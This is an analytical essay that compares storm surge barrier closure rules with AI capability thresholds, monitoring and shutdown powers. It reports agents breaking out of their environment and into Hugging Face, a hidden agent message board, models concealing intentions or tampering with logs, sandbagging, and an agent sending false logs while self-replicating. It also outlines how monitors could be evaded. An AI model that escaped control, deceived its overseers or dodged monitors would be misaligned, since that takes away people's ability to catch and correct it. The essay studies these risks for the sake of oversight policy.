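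Six days earlier the forecast had been too high. Operators raised the barrier for a predicted tide of 130 cm, but the tide reached only 120 cm, according to ANSA (2020). The closure kept the city dry and was correct under the final threshold, though it was a false closure under the test-phase threshold.

### Capability thresholds and the case of Astra

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety policies describing how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Most thresholds are described in words, although xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers, including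 at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, either of two abilities makes a model Critical:

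- It can find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. Such attacks are called zero-day exploits.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

These criteria are specific enough to be useful, but people can look at the same event and disagree about whether a model meets them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models involved were Critical. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought this was the plain reading of the criteria, but conceded that "of all severity levels" leaves room for dispute,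 since it might require flaws that give an attacker control of the core of an operating system. OpenAI did not directly answer whether the models were Critical. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as High.

The company was more forthcoming about its next model, Astra, which had no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, based on several days of tests and on expert judgement. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

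OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, so the test could not measure how far Astra's ability exceeded its maximum score. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests run by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the host computer, and it combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control.

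Acting on "cannot rule out" follows the same logic as the Dutch team's use of the upper edge of the forecast. A company that waited for certainty would have continued for another 25 days with weaker controls. But OpenAI attached no probability to the phrase, so whether a risk can be ruled out depends a good deal on how cautious or optimistic the evaluator is.

Evaluations are also more like a gauge than a forecast in that OpenAI was testing a model that already had the ability, even if it had not yet caused harm. Testing at that point is early enough to prevent misuse by the public, because the developer can still hold back the release. It may be too late to prevent the model itself from doing damage inside the company.

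A developer could try using the cost-loss rule instead of a description in words. The threshold would then depend heavily on what people do with a pause, because L is the loss that the pause avoids. Suppose again that a disaster would do damage worth a thousand times the yearly value of keeping AI running, and that a two-week pause costs two weeks of that value. If the pause would prevent the disaster, C / L is 1 in 26,000, and the developer should pause whenever the probability of disaster exceeds about 0.004%. No evaluation can distinguish 0.004% from zero, so the developer would be pausing all the time. If two weeks of extra safety work would prevent only one such disaster in a hundred, L is a hundred times smaller and the threshold rises to about 0.4%, which is still very low. Storm surge barriers don't have this complication, because a closed barrier holds back the sea without anyone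 having to invent anything in the meantime.

### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI's framework also has a Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes progress from one generation of models to the next five times as fast for several months.

Both conditions would be met late, as if a barrier's team went to its posts only once the water was over the dike. A model that does AI research better than the best humans can already contribute to the feedback loop that the threshold is supposed to prevent. The second condition allows six months at five times the normal speed, which amounts to two and a half years of progress before anyone has to act.

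They are also hard to measure. OpenAI has not specified a test for a superhuman research scientist, and it is unclear how much improvement counts as a generation. Even the ordinary speed of progress is uncertain: the research group Epoch AI estimates that training methods take between 4.5 and 14.3 months to double in efficiency, a roughly threefold range. A fivefold acceleration would stand out, but perhaps only after it had lasted some time.

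A high threshold would cause few false closures, and few people would dispute the need to act once a model had passed it, but these advantages matter only if there is still time to close. A better candidate might be the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR already estimates this "time horizon", and a developer could promise to halt when it reaches, say, two months. The figure would be arbitrary, as 3 m is to some extent, but people could check whether a model had reached it. It would be difficult to find enough two-month tasks, and enough people to spend two months on each for comparison.

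Anthropic has used a lower threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a doubling of speed rather than a fivefold increase. The threshold is also met if the company expects a doubling but has not observed one. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

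This is the closest that an AI company has come to closing on a forecast, and in principle it is clearly better than waiting for an observed speed-up, which is risky because the evidence is noisy. Anthropic had fitted a straight line through the scores of eight of its models on a capability index, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was 1 point above it, within the margin of error. Whether someone saw acceleration could therefore depend on which of the two models they looked at.

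Outsiders cannot easily check a company's expectations. Dutch forecasters publish a predicted water level, which can be compared with the actual level within a day or so. A company that expects its research to accelerate bases that forecast on internal data and on plans that it may change, partly because of the forecast itself. If the company slows down and the acceleration never comes, nobody will know whether the threshold worked or the forecast was wrong. Anthropic would make its threshold more credible by recording its expectations as dated, numerical forecasts and publishing the errors.

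### Perplexity as a water level

OpenAI has proposed a measure that looks much more like a water level. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He thinks most of what modern models can do comes from training on this one task, and that other methods mainly put those abilities to use.

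A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Let p be the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The model's loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were always choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that developers promise not to go below.

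Altman and Brockman proposed limits that would be measured by perplexity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number on a continuous scale, with no top score for a model to reach. Developers can measure it during pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, and use it to predict how strong the model will be at the end of that stage. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it much better than computing power alone for that reason.

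Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he had three objections to basing a limit on it.

The first is that it misses much of what makes models capable. Perplexity describes the raw model after pretraining, before developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions, to teach it to write code, solve scientific problems and behave well. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved by 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the result also held for the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov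 is not sure that it would hold, particularly if a limit left developers with no other way to improve.

That possibility is close to another of Kaplan's objections, that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. They would put their effort where nobody was measuring. Barrier engineers have never had this problem, because where they put their gauges does not affect where the sea rises.

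Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. Under a limit of this kind, a developer would cheat by making a model look worse than it is. For example, it could omit from pretraining the kind of text that inspectors use for the measurement, then teach the same material afterwards. Inspectors could respond by using secret and varied texts, but the developer would still control what went into each stage of training.

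It seems reasonable to use perplexity as an action level rather than as the closing threshold. A new low in perplexity would require the developer to run its full set of dangerous-capability tests on the finished model, and the results would determine whether to stop. This would keep the early warning. If the developer also ran the tests at regular intervals regardless of perplexity, it would gain less from gaming the figure.

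### A checklist for a usable threshold

Someone designing or judging a threshold for an AI system can ask four things about it.

- Is it observable? Two independent teams with the same model should agree on whether it has passed. They would agree about a time horizon more often than about a "superhuman research scientist". If the threshold depends on an expectation, someone should write the forecast down with its margin of error and later compare it with what happened.
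- Is it early enough? Add up the time needed to notice, decide and stop, and check that the harm takes longer to arrive. Venice had gates that rise in half an hour and a procedure that took two days. If the margin is thin, add an action level.
- Is it hard to game? Consider who gains from a reading on the safe side of the line. For AI that includes the developer, its competitors and possibly the model, which may underperform on purpose. A threshold that combines several measurements, some of them taken after all training is complete, is harder to get around.
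- Is it tied to one action? The Dutch team has one instruction for each of its two levels. A capability threshold that leads to "stronger safeguards" leaves the developer to decide, under pressure, whether that means a new filter or a halt. The policy should name the action in advance, together with the model and the activity that it applies to.

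## Deciding who closes the gate and how fast

Someone or something has to decide whether the water will pass the threshold, and close the barrier if so. At the Oosterschelde barrier, people do this, with an automatic system as backup. At the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, a computer does it under human supervision. Designers of AI shutdown measures have to make the same choice between people and an automatic system, often for events that give less warning. They also have to decide whether the people involved should work for the developer or for a government.

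### People first, or a computer first

An operator normally starts the closure of the Oosterschelde barrier by hand, and nobody has yet needed the automatic emergency system.

People can handle cases that a simple rule leaves out. Rijkswaterstaat also closes the barrier against extremely polluted water, which a water-level gauge would not detect. The team has rehearsed procedures for many problems, including a malfunctioning gate. It can also act when the forecast is wrong, as it did during storm Franklin, when a computer using only the forecast would have left the gates open.

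But people can arrive late, misread a forecast, or hesitate because a closure is expensive. Walraven, the Rijkswaterstaat adviser, says the responsibility does not suit everyone. The agency is working on a learning centre for staff at all six of its storm surge barriers.

The Maeslant barrier's decision computer uses forecasts and measurements to calculate how high the water will rise, and orders the closure if the result passes the threshold. Its designers doubted that people doing a rare task under stress could be as reliable as the barrier required. Closing the barrier also stops ships from reaching Rotterdam, and automating the decision prevents anyone from persuading an operator to wait for one more ship.

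The computer can fail if it receives a bad forecast, contains a programming error or meets a situation that its programmers did not foresee. The closing procedure is also complicated because river water builds up behind the Maeslant barrier's gates, and the barrier sometimes has to let it out during the storm. Sewberath-Misser (2022), in *Improving the reliability of the Maeslant barrier in the Delta21 configuration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that this step greatly increases the failure probability of some components. However, simplifying a closing procedure can make the whole system less safe. The thesis examined a plan in which large pumps would discharge the river water instead. The chance that the barrier fails to close would drop by at most about 10%, but the chance of a flood in Rotterdam would rise by 53%, from a very low level, because the barrier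 could no longer discharge the river.

How the person and the computer are connected probably matters more than which of them goes first. Suppose that each of them misses one dangerous storm in 50 and wrongly calls for a closure in one harmless storm in 50, and that their errors are independent. These figures are invented, but they show the size of the effect:

| | Missed closures | False closures |
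|---|---|---|
| Either can close the gate | 1 in 2,500 dangerous storms | About 1 in 25 harmless storms |
| Both must agree | About 1 in 25 dangerous storms | 1 in 2,500 harmless storms |

The Oosterschelde barrier has the first arrangement. An AI company that requires a person to approve every shutdown its software proposes has the second. Human approval guards against false closures but makes missed closures more likely.

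The benefit of the first arrangement depends on the person and the computer making independent errors. If both relied on the same forecast, one bad forecast would cause both to err, a common-cause failure. The Oosterschelde's emergency system avoids this particular failure by using measurements.

### The time budget

Whoever decides needs enough time. The warning has to come early enough that

warning time > time to assemble + time to decide + time to close

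The Oosterschelde barrier gets 16 to 24 hours of warning and takes about 75 minutes to close. That leaves at least 14 hours and 45 minutes for people to assemble and decide whether to close it.

During storm Corrie, the gates began to move more than 13 hours after the forecast, and the last one was due to be down 80 minutes before high water. The team could have closed them earlier, but it timed the closure to the water level inside the estuary.

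When either people or a computer could decide in time, designers can choose between them based on reliability alone. In Venice in 2020, the gates were fast, but the two-day decision procedure took longer than the time available.

AI differs in two ways. Storm forecasters see the surge coming, whereas the monitoring of an AI agent usually starts the clock when the agent has already done something. The time it takes to notice therefore also has to fit into the budget:

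time from first sign to serious harm > time to notice + assemble + decide + stop

The other difference is that nobody knows the left-hand side, the time available to respond, very well. An agent might spend days or only minutes on something harmful, and a company has few past incidents from which to estimate which is more likely. The company can, however, measure and shorten everything on the right-hand side.

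### The warnings of July 2026

One of those few incidents is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) starts its account earlier, with an unauthorised message board that emerged among the agents and reappeared after a wipe. The board was a sign that the agents were doing something their developers had not intended.

According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It had reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

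OpenAI had monitoring, but in the wrong places. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the monitoring concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which the company considered the riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, but the harm had already happened.

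OpenAI says its present monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, people would have had time to meet, decide and stop the system. The time was lost in noticing the problem, so a faster stopping mechanism would not have helped.

The dates also point to a problem with relying on a government to give the order. When Hugging Face went to the police, it could not tell them which company's systems to stop. An official with full legal power to order a shutdown would not have known either until someone traced the attack to OpenAI or OpenAI came forward.

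### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI published a new monitoring procedure on 18 August. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity.

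If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to "conclusively determine" that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The two periods add up to an hour, plus the time it takes to stop the run. That is fast enough with more than a day's warning, but too slow if an agent can do serious damage in 20 minutes. The hour also starts only when the detectors pick something up.

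In August the requirement covered all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. By November OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That closes most of the gap that mattered in July.

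#### What the default does to false closures

The most important feature of the rule is that an alarm stops the run unless someone shows that the alarm is false, so the run stops when the teams are unsure. Under most procedures, a run continues until someone shows that it is dangerous.

In an invented example, the system sends 100 of its most serious alerts, and two are real. Within half an hour, the teams can clear 78 of the 98 false alerts, and they never clear a real one by mistake. That leaves 22 unresolved alerts, including the two real ones, so the chance that any one of them is real rises from 2% to about 9%.

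Under OpenAI's default, the teams pause all 22 activities. They stop both real incidents, and the other 20 pauses are false closures. If they paused only when an alert was more likely real than not, they would pause nothing and miss both incidents.

By the cost-loss rule, catching two incidents is worth 20 false closures if stopping a real incident avoids a loss more than 11 times the cost of a pause. That condition is easy to meet when a pause affects one training run for an afternoon, but it would be much harder to meet if each alert took a service away from millions of users. The default makes sense largely because OpenAI applies it to a single activity.

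OpenAI can also reduce false closures without making the detectors less sensitive. If better logs and tools let the teams clear 90 of the false alerts instead of 78, only eight false closures remain, and the teams still stop both incidents.

#### Where the default could fail

Under this default, OpenAI still relies on the teams to pause the activity, so it continues if nobody answers the page. The Oosterschelde's emergency system covers this case. A similar backup for AI would pause the run automatically after 30 minutes unless someone had cleared the alert. This improvement seems to have little downside, at least for runs that engineers can resume from a saved copy.

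The published rule also requires paging three teams but doesn't name one person to decide. The research team may want its run to continue, and the three teams can spend half an hour working out who is in charge. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, recommends naming one accountable decision-maker and a deputy for each level of escalation.

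The evidence may be misleading. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work by Anthropic scientists, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. Pachocki told Fortune that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. OpenAI also monitors what the agents do with their tools, which helps, but a capable agent might tamper with those records too.

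Finally, a team that has seen 20 false alerts may clear the next one too quickly, or managers may press engineers to make the detectors raise fewer alerts. The word "conclusively" offers some protection against hasty clearing. Publishing how many alerts the teams receive, clear and act on would offer some protection against both problems, particularly if someone later checked a sample of the cleared alerts.

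Even with the rule in place, agents escaped a secure test environment again in September, and OpenAI paused training a second time, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI wrote its own rule and can change it. A bill in the US Congress would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in.

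The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers that technology to others, for example as an online service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

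Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so these figures could change.

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The list does not explicitly include stopping training. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, and the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

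#### When the Secretary could give the order

The Secretary could act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
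- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own parameters. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary could thus order a shutdown only after an incident, not just because evaluators expected one the next month. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds more like acting on a forecast. But the bill mentions "credible risk" only in the part about which abilities companies should have.

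A shutdown order that has to wait for an incident resembles a barrier that closes only on measurements, a design that failed the Dutch safety standard. The seriousness of the problem depends on the kind of incident. If the Secretary has to wait for ten deaths, the order comes too late to prevent them. Concealment and interference with a shutdown can both occur before any physical harm, so an order based on them might still come early enough.

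These early triggers are also very broad. AI agents often do things that nobody intended, so someone reading the triggers literally could count a fairly minor case as a loss-of-control scenario. The main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which leaves a lot to the Secretary's judgement.

Representative Ted Lieu's kill switch bill might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the breach began inside a test with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Even so, the model was unreleased, and the bill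 covers technology that a company offers to others. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, which makes the gap less surprising. Closing it would take an amendment covering internal use and tests in which agents escape their environment.

#### Consultation, appeal and penalties

Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto it. The bill sets no time limit for the consultation, and in an emergency that could matter more than who takes part.

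The company would then have to preserve the model's parameters and records, notify users as far as practical, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would check this by an audit or inspection and report to Congress.

A company that disagreed with the order could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so a company might wait up to a week for a result. It would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

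As with OpenAI's default, the closure comes first and the argument afterwards. That is sensible when delay is dangerous, but the company and its users bear the losses from a false closure while the same official who ordered it reconsiders.

Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its technology, so the maximum emergency penalty would be around 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could pay that penalty and keep 85% of its revenue, although the government could also go to court to enforce the order.

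At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January. If it doesn't, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill, but Lieu will then be in the House majority's leadership.

On 19 November three representatives released an outline of another proposal, a SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". That wording would allow an order before the harm occurs, whereas some of the triggers listed in the Kill Switch Act come too late. But as Bureau of AI notes, the available summaries do not specify what evidence would be enough to justify an order.

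### California's recommendations

California is considering its own shutdown power. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for frontier models, according to *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026). Newsom appointed three professors and a former White House chief digital officer to advise on the work.

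The state released the results on 18 November. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and it could cap recursive self-improvement.

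Verification is a useful addition, because an order achieves nothing if the company cannot carry it out. The testing requirement also covers models before release, the stage at which the July break-in began. But "emergency" is a matter of judgement, and without more precise criteria officials would have to decide what counts as one under time pressure.

California has not enacted these recommendations. Bureau of AI reports that the governor-elect intends to work with the legislature on them starting in January.

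For now California mostly relies on reports. The text of Senate Bill 53 on CounselStack, a legal database, gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. The federal bill also allows 15 days. These periods may be reasonable for learning from incidents, but they are very long for stopping one:

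| | What starts the clock | Time for alerting and deciding | Time for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oosterschelde barrier | Forecast, 16 to 24 hours ahead | At least 14 hours 45 minutes | About 75 minutes |
| OpenAI's rule | Monitoring picks up concerning activity | 30 minutes to alert, 30 minutes to clear | No stated limit |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Company becomes aware of an incident | Up to 15 days to report, no limit for deciding | As soon as practicable |
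| California's present law | Developer discovers an incident | Up to 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No shutdown power yet |

A government could act sooner if it learned of the incident another way. But if lawmakers want the power to be useful in a fast emergency, they should require companies to notify the government when they page their own teams, and let them file the full report later.

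### Who should hold the power

Lawmakers have moved quickly towards kill switches since the summer. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, on the legal site Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

The US government has already used such a power without clear rules. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of its two newest models, which in practice meant suspending them for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for when to use it. Such a standard would be the equivalent of the water level at which a barrier closes.

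The Oosterschelde barrier divides the work so that nobody has to decide during a storm how much the fishery is worth. A minister sets the threshold, forecasters predict the water level, and the Operations Team closes the gates. OpenAI sets its own threshold, judges whether a model has reached it, and carries out the pause, even though it loses money by pausing. Under the Kill Switch Act, Congress would list the incidents, the Secretary would decide whether one had occurred, and the company would stop the system. This divides the work better than OpenAI's arrangement does, but it is much slower.

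A government order also works only if the company can obey it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of escalating responses to a system that has escaped control. First, the developer monitors the system, revokes its access or shuts down the model. If that fails, the data centre operator acts, then network companies, and finally electricity grid operators. These later responses are less precise and involve people who know less about the model. If the companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic option is court action, which takes time.

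Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the early responses might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to, the AI may have compromised the systems needed to stop it, or people may not agree quickly enough that it is out of control. A capable AI could cause all four on purpose, for instance by deceiving the people who would give the order. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who decides and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

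One of their scenarios also shows a gap in the Kill Switch Act. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations while sending the firm false logs. The developer of the original model may be a covered company, but it has no operational control over the adapted agent. The firm controls the agent but probably earns far less than $500 million from the technology, so the Secretary could not order it to stop under the bill as written. It would be better for the law to cover whoever can stop the system, and to use revenue only to decide how much preparation it requires.

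No single person or office can make every decision to stop or restart an AI system. When a single agent may cause harm within minutes and stopping it unnecessarily would do little damage, software should stop it first and people should decide whether to restart it. For a whole training run, the developer's staff may have time to look first, as long as the run stops by default. Suspending a service that hospitals and utilities depend on can itself do harm, so a person should make that decision, and a government order is most useful there if the developer refuses to act.

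The developer's staff could still wrongly clear a real alert without the government hearing of it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) describes one proposal the state considered, which would embed independent third parties in frontier AI companies to verify their safety work. The state could go further and let these verifiers trigger a pause. Either they or the company could then close the gate, which would mean fewer missed closures but more false ones. The verifiers would need direct access to the alerts and logs, since a verifier who sees only what the company selects would probably make the same mistakes as the company.

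## Making sure that a closed gate stops the flow

Even when every gate is down, some water gets into the Oosterschelde. *Assessment of a storm surge barrier* (Fiolet, 2019), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, puts the total area of the gaps in the closed barrier at about 1,250 m². Its flow figures imply that the deepest gate leaves an opening of about 450 m² when stuck open, so the barrier in perfect order leaks nearly as much as a watertight barrier would with three such gates open. The Dutch can accept this because the estuary is large and has dikes around it. Only some AI shutdowns can be similarly incomplete without much harm.

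### How many gates can stay open

*Modelling a probabilistic safety management system for the Eastern-Scheldt storm-surge barrier* (Willems and Webbers, 2003), by two analysts at the Dutch ministry for public works, describes how to calculate the danger from a failed gate. A failed gate lets extra water into the estuary, which puts more load on the dikes. Whether that causes a flood depends on the kind of storm, the room left in the estuary and the strength of the dikes. Willems and Webbers therefore count a failure only when at least one ring of dikes gives way. Earlier studies had defined failure by a water level inside the estuary. BARCON, the project that calculated the closing rules, used 3.50 m above NAP.

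Willems and Webbers' model randomly draws a storm, a number of failed gates and a set of dike strengths. It then calculates, at each time step, how much water comes in and whether a dike fails. After perhaps 10,000 runs, the share that end in a dike failure is the estimated chance of a flood. Engineers already had water levels for 3,600 kinds of storm with the barrier fully closed. Repeating this for every number of failed gates would have taken 223,200 calculations, so Willems and Webbers proposed to distinguish one, two, three and four failed gates and to treat five or more as a failure of all 62.

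They had designed the model but not yet run it, so they could not say how many open gates would be dangerous in a given storm. A rough calculation gives some idea, using Fiolet's flow rates for the deepest gate, an estuary of about 350 km², and a sea level of 4 m above NAP for six and a quarter hours, about as long as a tide takes to rise.

| Gates stuck open | Level inside afterwards, starting at 1 m | Level inside afterwards, starting at 2 m |
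|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 m | 2.5 m |
| 1 | 1.8 m | 2.6 m |
| 4 | 2.3 m | 3.0 m |
| 10 | 3.2 m | 3.7 m |

The last column applies to long storms that bring several high waters. During these storms, the team alternates the level inside between 1 m and 2 m so that the waves do not keep hitting the same part of the dikes.

With one or even four gates open, the water inside would stay well below BARCON's flood limit of 3.50 m in this storm. Ten open gates would be dangerous if the water inside started at 2 m. The calculation overstates the danger by keeping the tide at its peak for six hours, which no real tide does. But it leaves out the wind, which piles up water at one end of the estuary, and a weak dike might fail below 3.50 m.

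The barrier and the dikes can partly replace each other. Willems and Webbers suggest that better maintenance of the barrier, or a different closing strategy, might remove the need to raise the dikes for many years.

### The damage behind one open gate

A single gate stuck open can still be dangerous because of the speed of the water. When the sea is 3 m higher than the estuary, water shoots through an open gate at 7.7 m/s. The stones that protect the seabed behind the barrier weigh 6 to 10 tonnes each close to the gates, but only 1 to 3 tonnes from about 50 m away. If the jet carries off enough of them, it starts to dig a hole in the sand underneath. The side of the hole can then slide, and a slide that reaches the barrier can undermine it.

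Fiolet estimated how likely a stuck gate is to destroy the barrier this way. If the jet stays concentrated along the bottom until it reaches the smaller stones, the chance is 3.4%. If the water spreads out as soon as it has passed the gate, the chance is about 4 in a billion. He expects the true value to be in between, but the two figures differ by a factor of almost nine million, so this range is not very informative. He also considered only one stuck gate at a time and left out the filling of the estuary. But the engineering firm Arcadis had already concluded in 2010 that a single gate failing to close was the barrier's weakest point.

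The two studies therefore treat the position of the gate differently. Willems and Webbers assume that it doesn't matter which gate fails. That is reasonable for estimating how much water comes in, but position matters a lot for damage to the seabed, which is worst when the deepest gates fail.

### How much can get past an AI shutdown

For some AI hazards, the harm is roughly proportional to use, so stopping most of the use is enough. If criminals use a model to write fraudulent messages, a shutdown that stops 95% of the messages prevents about 95% of the harm, and spam filters and banks can catch some of the rest.

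With other hazards, one success is enough to cause harm. Someone who wants help designing a virus needs only one working account, so cutting off 95% of accounts may achieve very little.

A harmful agent that can copy itself is worse still. Suppose that 1,000 copies are running and that a shutdown stops each of them with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is

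1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If surviving agents double in number every day, a single one becomes more than 1,000 again in ten days. The closest equivalent in a barrier is the hole in the seabed behind a stuck gate, which also starts small and can grow until the whole structure fails. But the tide turns after about six hours, which gives engineers a chance to repair the hole, whereas nothing comparable interrupts an agent.

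Someone designing an AI shutdown should therefore decide how much may get through before deciding how to stop it. That amount also depends on the defences behind the shutdown, just as it depends on the dikes behind a storm surge barrier. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), another MIRI paper, lists several defences that could play this role. Cloud providers and online financial services could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for a runaway agent to rent computers or handle money. Companies could find and fix security flaws before an agent exploits them. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could have circuit breakers that keep one failure from spreading. Such defences would be useful even if the shutdown worked badly, and they would also protect against systems nobody had thought to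 shut down.

### Ways round a stopped service

A person who loses access to an AI service has several alternatives:

- Another host. A customer whom one cloud provider cuts off can go to another, perhaps in a country with weaker rules, or use their own chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 possible controls, finds that providers can already cut off customers in this way but cannot close these two routes. A customer can also spread a large job over several providers, so that none of them sees all of it.
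- An older version. A developer may stop its newest model and keep the previous one running. That works well if the problem is a fault in the new model. If the problem is a dangerous ability that the old model has too, the shutdown achieves little.
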